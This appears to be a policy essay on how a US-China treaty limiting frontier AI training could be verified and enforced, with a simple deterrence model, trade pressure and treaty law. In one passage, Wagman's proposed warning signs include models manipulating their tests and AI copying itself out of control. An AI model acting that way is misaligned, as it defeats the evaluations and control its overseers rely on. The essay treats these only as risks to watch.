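Even a government that accepts inspection may break the agreement later. Suppose that undetected cheating gains it G, and detected cheating costs it L, both measured against what it would get by complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating has an expected value of

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is negative, and compliance pays, when

p > G / (G + L)

If G is 10 and L is 30, inspectors need only a 25% chance of catching a violation. If G is 100 and L is 10, they need 91%. The units don't matter, because only the ratio of G to L affects the result.

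| Gain from undetected cheating | L = 10 | L = 30 | L = 100 | L = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 100 | 91% | 77% | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 77% |

G depends largely on whether leaders think a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. If a rival can copy an advance within a year, a secret training run gains a lead of at most a year, and moderate inspection can deter it. If the first country to build superintelligence would permanently dominate all the others, almost no realistic inspection would deter a secret run.

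If each of 100 people has a 1% chance per year of exposing a hidden site, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them will do so within ten months. That is more than enough to deter cheating if deterrence requires a 25% chance of detection, but far too low if it requires 91%. If the government chose its staff so well that each person's yearly chance was only 0.1%, the chance of exposure within ten months would fall to about 8%, which is too low to deter cheating in either case.

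American officials talk as though G were enormous. Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). Yet the US government was still willing to license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, which is hard to reconcile with believing that the race will decide everything. Chinese leaders presumably hear this rhetoric too, and it gives them reason to expect that Washington would cheat.

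Fear of losing control of AI pulls the other way. Suppose a successful secret project would bring a gain of 100, but has a probability q of ending in a catastrophe that costs its own government 900. Then

G = (1 − q) × 100 − q × 900

If q is 10%, G is zero and the government has no reason to cheat, even if nobody is watching. If q is 5%, G is 50, and with L at 10, inspectors would still need an 83% chance of detecting cheating to deter it. The case for a treaty therefore depends heavily on its supporters' belief that superintelligence would kill its builders. A government would have to hold that belief fairly strongly for it to prevent cheating without good inspection.

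False accusations complicate matters. If an honest government has a chance f of suffering the penalty anyway, it loses f × L by complying, and the condition becomes

p > (G + f × L) / (G + L)

With G at 10 and L at 30, a false-accusation rate of 20% raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25% to 40%. Harsh penalties therefore require careful investigation first, and there may not be enough time for it.

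The model does not account for leaders who misjudge these numbers, care about their reputation or disagree among themselves. It also treats L as fixed, though a cheater caught after finishing a powerful AI model may be much harder to punish than one caught in the first week.

### Bargains that ask for less

Because a country would gain a lot by breaking a cap, Daley considers an agreement that doesn't limit the size of training runs. The United States and China would each announce any run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. National law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical office would compare these records with chip inventories and could ask for access to a site if the two didn't match.

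G is smaller here because a country that wants a large model can train it openly, so hiding the run gains it only surprise. A warning agreement could therefore work with weaker inspection than a cap would need. It would also make it less likely that one government discovers late that its rival is far ahead and rushes to catch up.

Daley's conditions are that both countries expect development to continue, that neither thinks a small lead will bring a lasting monopoly, and that each fears a sudden scramble more than it values secrecy. If a large enough lead would be decisive, the leader has no reason to warn anyone. Trump's remark about not opening up suggests he sees it this way. A warning also doesn't stop a dangerous run, so the agreement would help those who fear the other country's advantage much more than those who fear the technology itself.

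Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries agree on warning signs and on which kinds of development would slow or stop when those signs appear. She thinks they can't agree on privacy, censorship or military use, but that neither gains from AI that copies itself out of control or helps someone build a biological weapon. The warning signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their tests, and unusual jumps in compute.

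Wagman accepts that verification can't be perfect. It has to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that compliance is the rational choice, as in the model above. Her proposal is attractive because governments don't have to agree today that AI is close to catastrophe. But outsiders can see a jump in compute far more easily than a model's behaviour in a private test. The leading country would also usually trigger the brake before its rival. Unless the rival had to stop too, it would catch up, which is what Trump accuses China of wanting.

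Twelve scholars from the United States, China and elsewhere have tried to prepare the technical groundwork together. Their paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026), examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "no training run at this site exceeded 10^26 FLOP" is a checkable claim, while "keep AI under human control" is a broad goal.

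They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure, and caution that some of the mechanisms are more developed than others. They also want research on verification that both countries can trust. Each country would suspect an instrument that the other had built alone, however well it worked. The paper shows that Chinese and American experts can discuss verification in public, but it doesn't state either government's position. The scholars say that acceptable arrangements will require work with public authorities and industry.

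### Putting pressure on China

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein don't expect shared concern to be enough. They think China won't sign an agreement that leaves it permanently second, so they argue that the United States has to offer a mutual one. If China refuses, the United States must be ready to threaten its trade, a tactic they call trade throttling.

A government signs when the agreement is worth more to it than the alternative. Let V be the value China places on a deal, W the value it places on continuing the race, and T the loss from American trade restrictions if it refuses. It accepts if

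V > W − T

A trade threat can persuade China to accept a deal that is worth moderately too little to it. But if China thinks the race will decide who dominates the century, it may value winning too highly for any trade threat to change its mind. Treating the two countries more equally would instead make the deal worth more to China, at less cost to both economies.

China can restrict trade too. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, which reduced supplies to the United States. The current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and The Straits Times reports that Beijing had already threatened countermeasures against the November chip rules. Carrying out an American threat to restrict trade would damage both economies, so the threat is believable only if Washington would rather bear the damage than go without a deal. A president who calls AI regulation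 a danger to American wealth would struggle to make that threat believable.

Trade pressure may be more useful after signing. If the threat of losing valuable trade raised L from 10 to 100, the required chance of detection for a G of 100 would fall from 91% to 50%. But this works only if the United States eases its restrictions when China complies. If they stay in place whatever China does, as Beijing may fear, China loses no additional trade by violating the agreement.

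In May, Bessent said he didn't think there would be discussions with China on AI if China were leading, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He may be right that the American lead is why China is talking, but that lead also gives Washington less reason to accept limits. The best time for an agreement may therefore be when neither government is confident of winning.

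### Punishing a violator

A penalty deters only to the extent that the violator expects to suffer it. If a government thinks there is an even chance that its rival would back down, an L of 30 has an expected value of only 15, and the required chance of detection for a G of 10 rises from 25% to 40%.

The United Nations Security Council couldn't impose sanctions on either power, because each has a veto. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint would bring UN sanctions back automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could use its veto to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result. A compute treaty could also make its penalties automatic, but it couldn't force a great power to accept them.

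Under a similar rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's agreement, by contrast, would let either power block an inspection of its own sites. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments hesitate to make a formal accusation that could turn out to be wrong or expose an intelligence source.

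They may also be slow to act on an accusation. In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 treaty. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty five years later. That was a slow response even for a missile dispute, and a forbidden training run may take only months.

A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe, although force would be faster. Resuming training is a more believable response. It requires no vote or military strike, and it takes away the benefit the violator got from the other side's restraint. It works only if the violation is detected before the violator is far ahead, so early detection matters more for an AI treaty than a heavier penalty. Governments should agree in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the response will be, as Daley recommends.

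This response has an obvious drawback for someone who fears loss of control. If punishing a violator means restarting the race, enforcement relies on a threat to bring about the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Countries outside the agreement

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a deal between them would cover most of it. But the other 10% is roughly two million H100-equivalents, which could perform 10^27 FLOP in about two weeks if anyone could combine them all.

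Most of those chips are spread among many owners, and a country that wanted to use them for a frontier project would also need skilled developers. A more immediate danger is that companies from the two signatories move their work abroad. Chinese companies already rent chips in foreign data centres, which is why the November rules target remote access. An agreement would have to bind each country's companies wherever they train their models, and countries with large rental businesses would have to let someone check compliance.

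Wagman once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets rules against money laundering. Through this body, a limited group of countries can influence others without a treaty. The members review each other's controls, and the body publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks are wary of dealing with listed countries, so governments outside the group also have reason to adopt its rules. Chip suppliers could apply similar pressure, since any country that wants a large cluster has to buy from a few firms.

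That example also shows the limits of such pressure, since the Task Force has listed many smaller countries but never the United States or China. Chip suppliers could likewise pressure a small state that depends on imported hardware, but this would work less well if China began exporting large numbers of its own chips without supporting the rules.

Several of the countries that matter most are home to suppliers rather than large computing clusters. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could together block a plan that required their companies to report every sale, and they might want influence over the rules in return for cooperating. Taiwan is a particular problem because it makes most of the world's advanced chips and Beijing won't treat it as a state.

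### Would an American promise last?

Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 can block one if all 100 vote. The Senate approved the 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to 5. In 1999, a treaty banning all nuclear tests got only 48 votes, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. An AI treaty could fail in the same way because of the remaining doubt that Daley describes.

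A president can avoid that vote by signing an executive agreement, either alone or with the approval of a majority in each house of Congress. The dialogue and the incident channel needed no Senate vote. A limit on training would be more contentious. A 1961 law prevents the president from restricting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, and nobody has settled whether AI chips could count as armaments. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private data centres. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 that lets inspectors enter facilities with the owner's consent or a warrant.

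Support in Congress is hard to predict. In November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. She could vote on an agreement that went through both houses, but not on a treaty. Other Democrats mainly want stricter chip controls on China, and the party made gains in the November elections. If their view prevails, Congress could refuse the chip concessions that Beijing would probably ask for.

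An agreement that rests on the president's authority alone is easy to abandon. Barack Obama never submitted the 2015 Iran agreement to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump left it in 2018 although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Senate consent gives limited protection, because presidents have also left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty on missile defences in this way in 2002, as Trump did from the 1987 missile treaty in 2019.

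Beijing would therefore have to consider whether it trusts Trump and who might succeed him. He leaves office in January 2029, while the halt MIRI proposes could last for decades. A US law regulating large clusters would make withdrawal harder, because a new president would need Congress to repeal it before American companies could train without limits again. China's leaders face no comparable check, so American negotiators would have to rely more on inspection and on what Beijing would lose by breaking the agreement.
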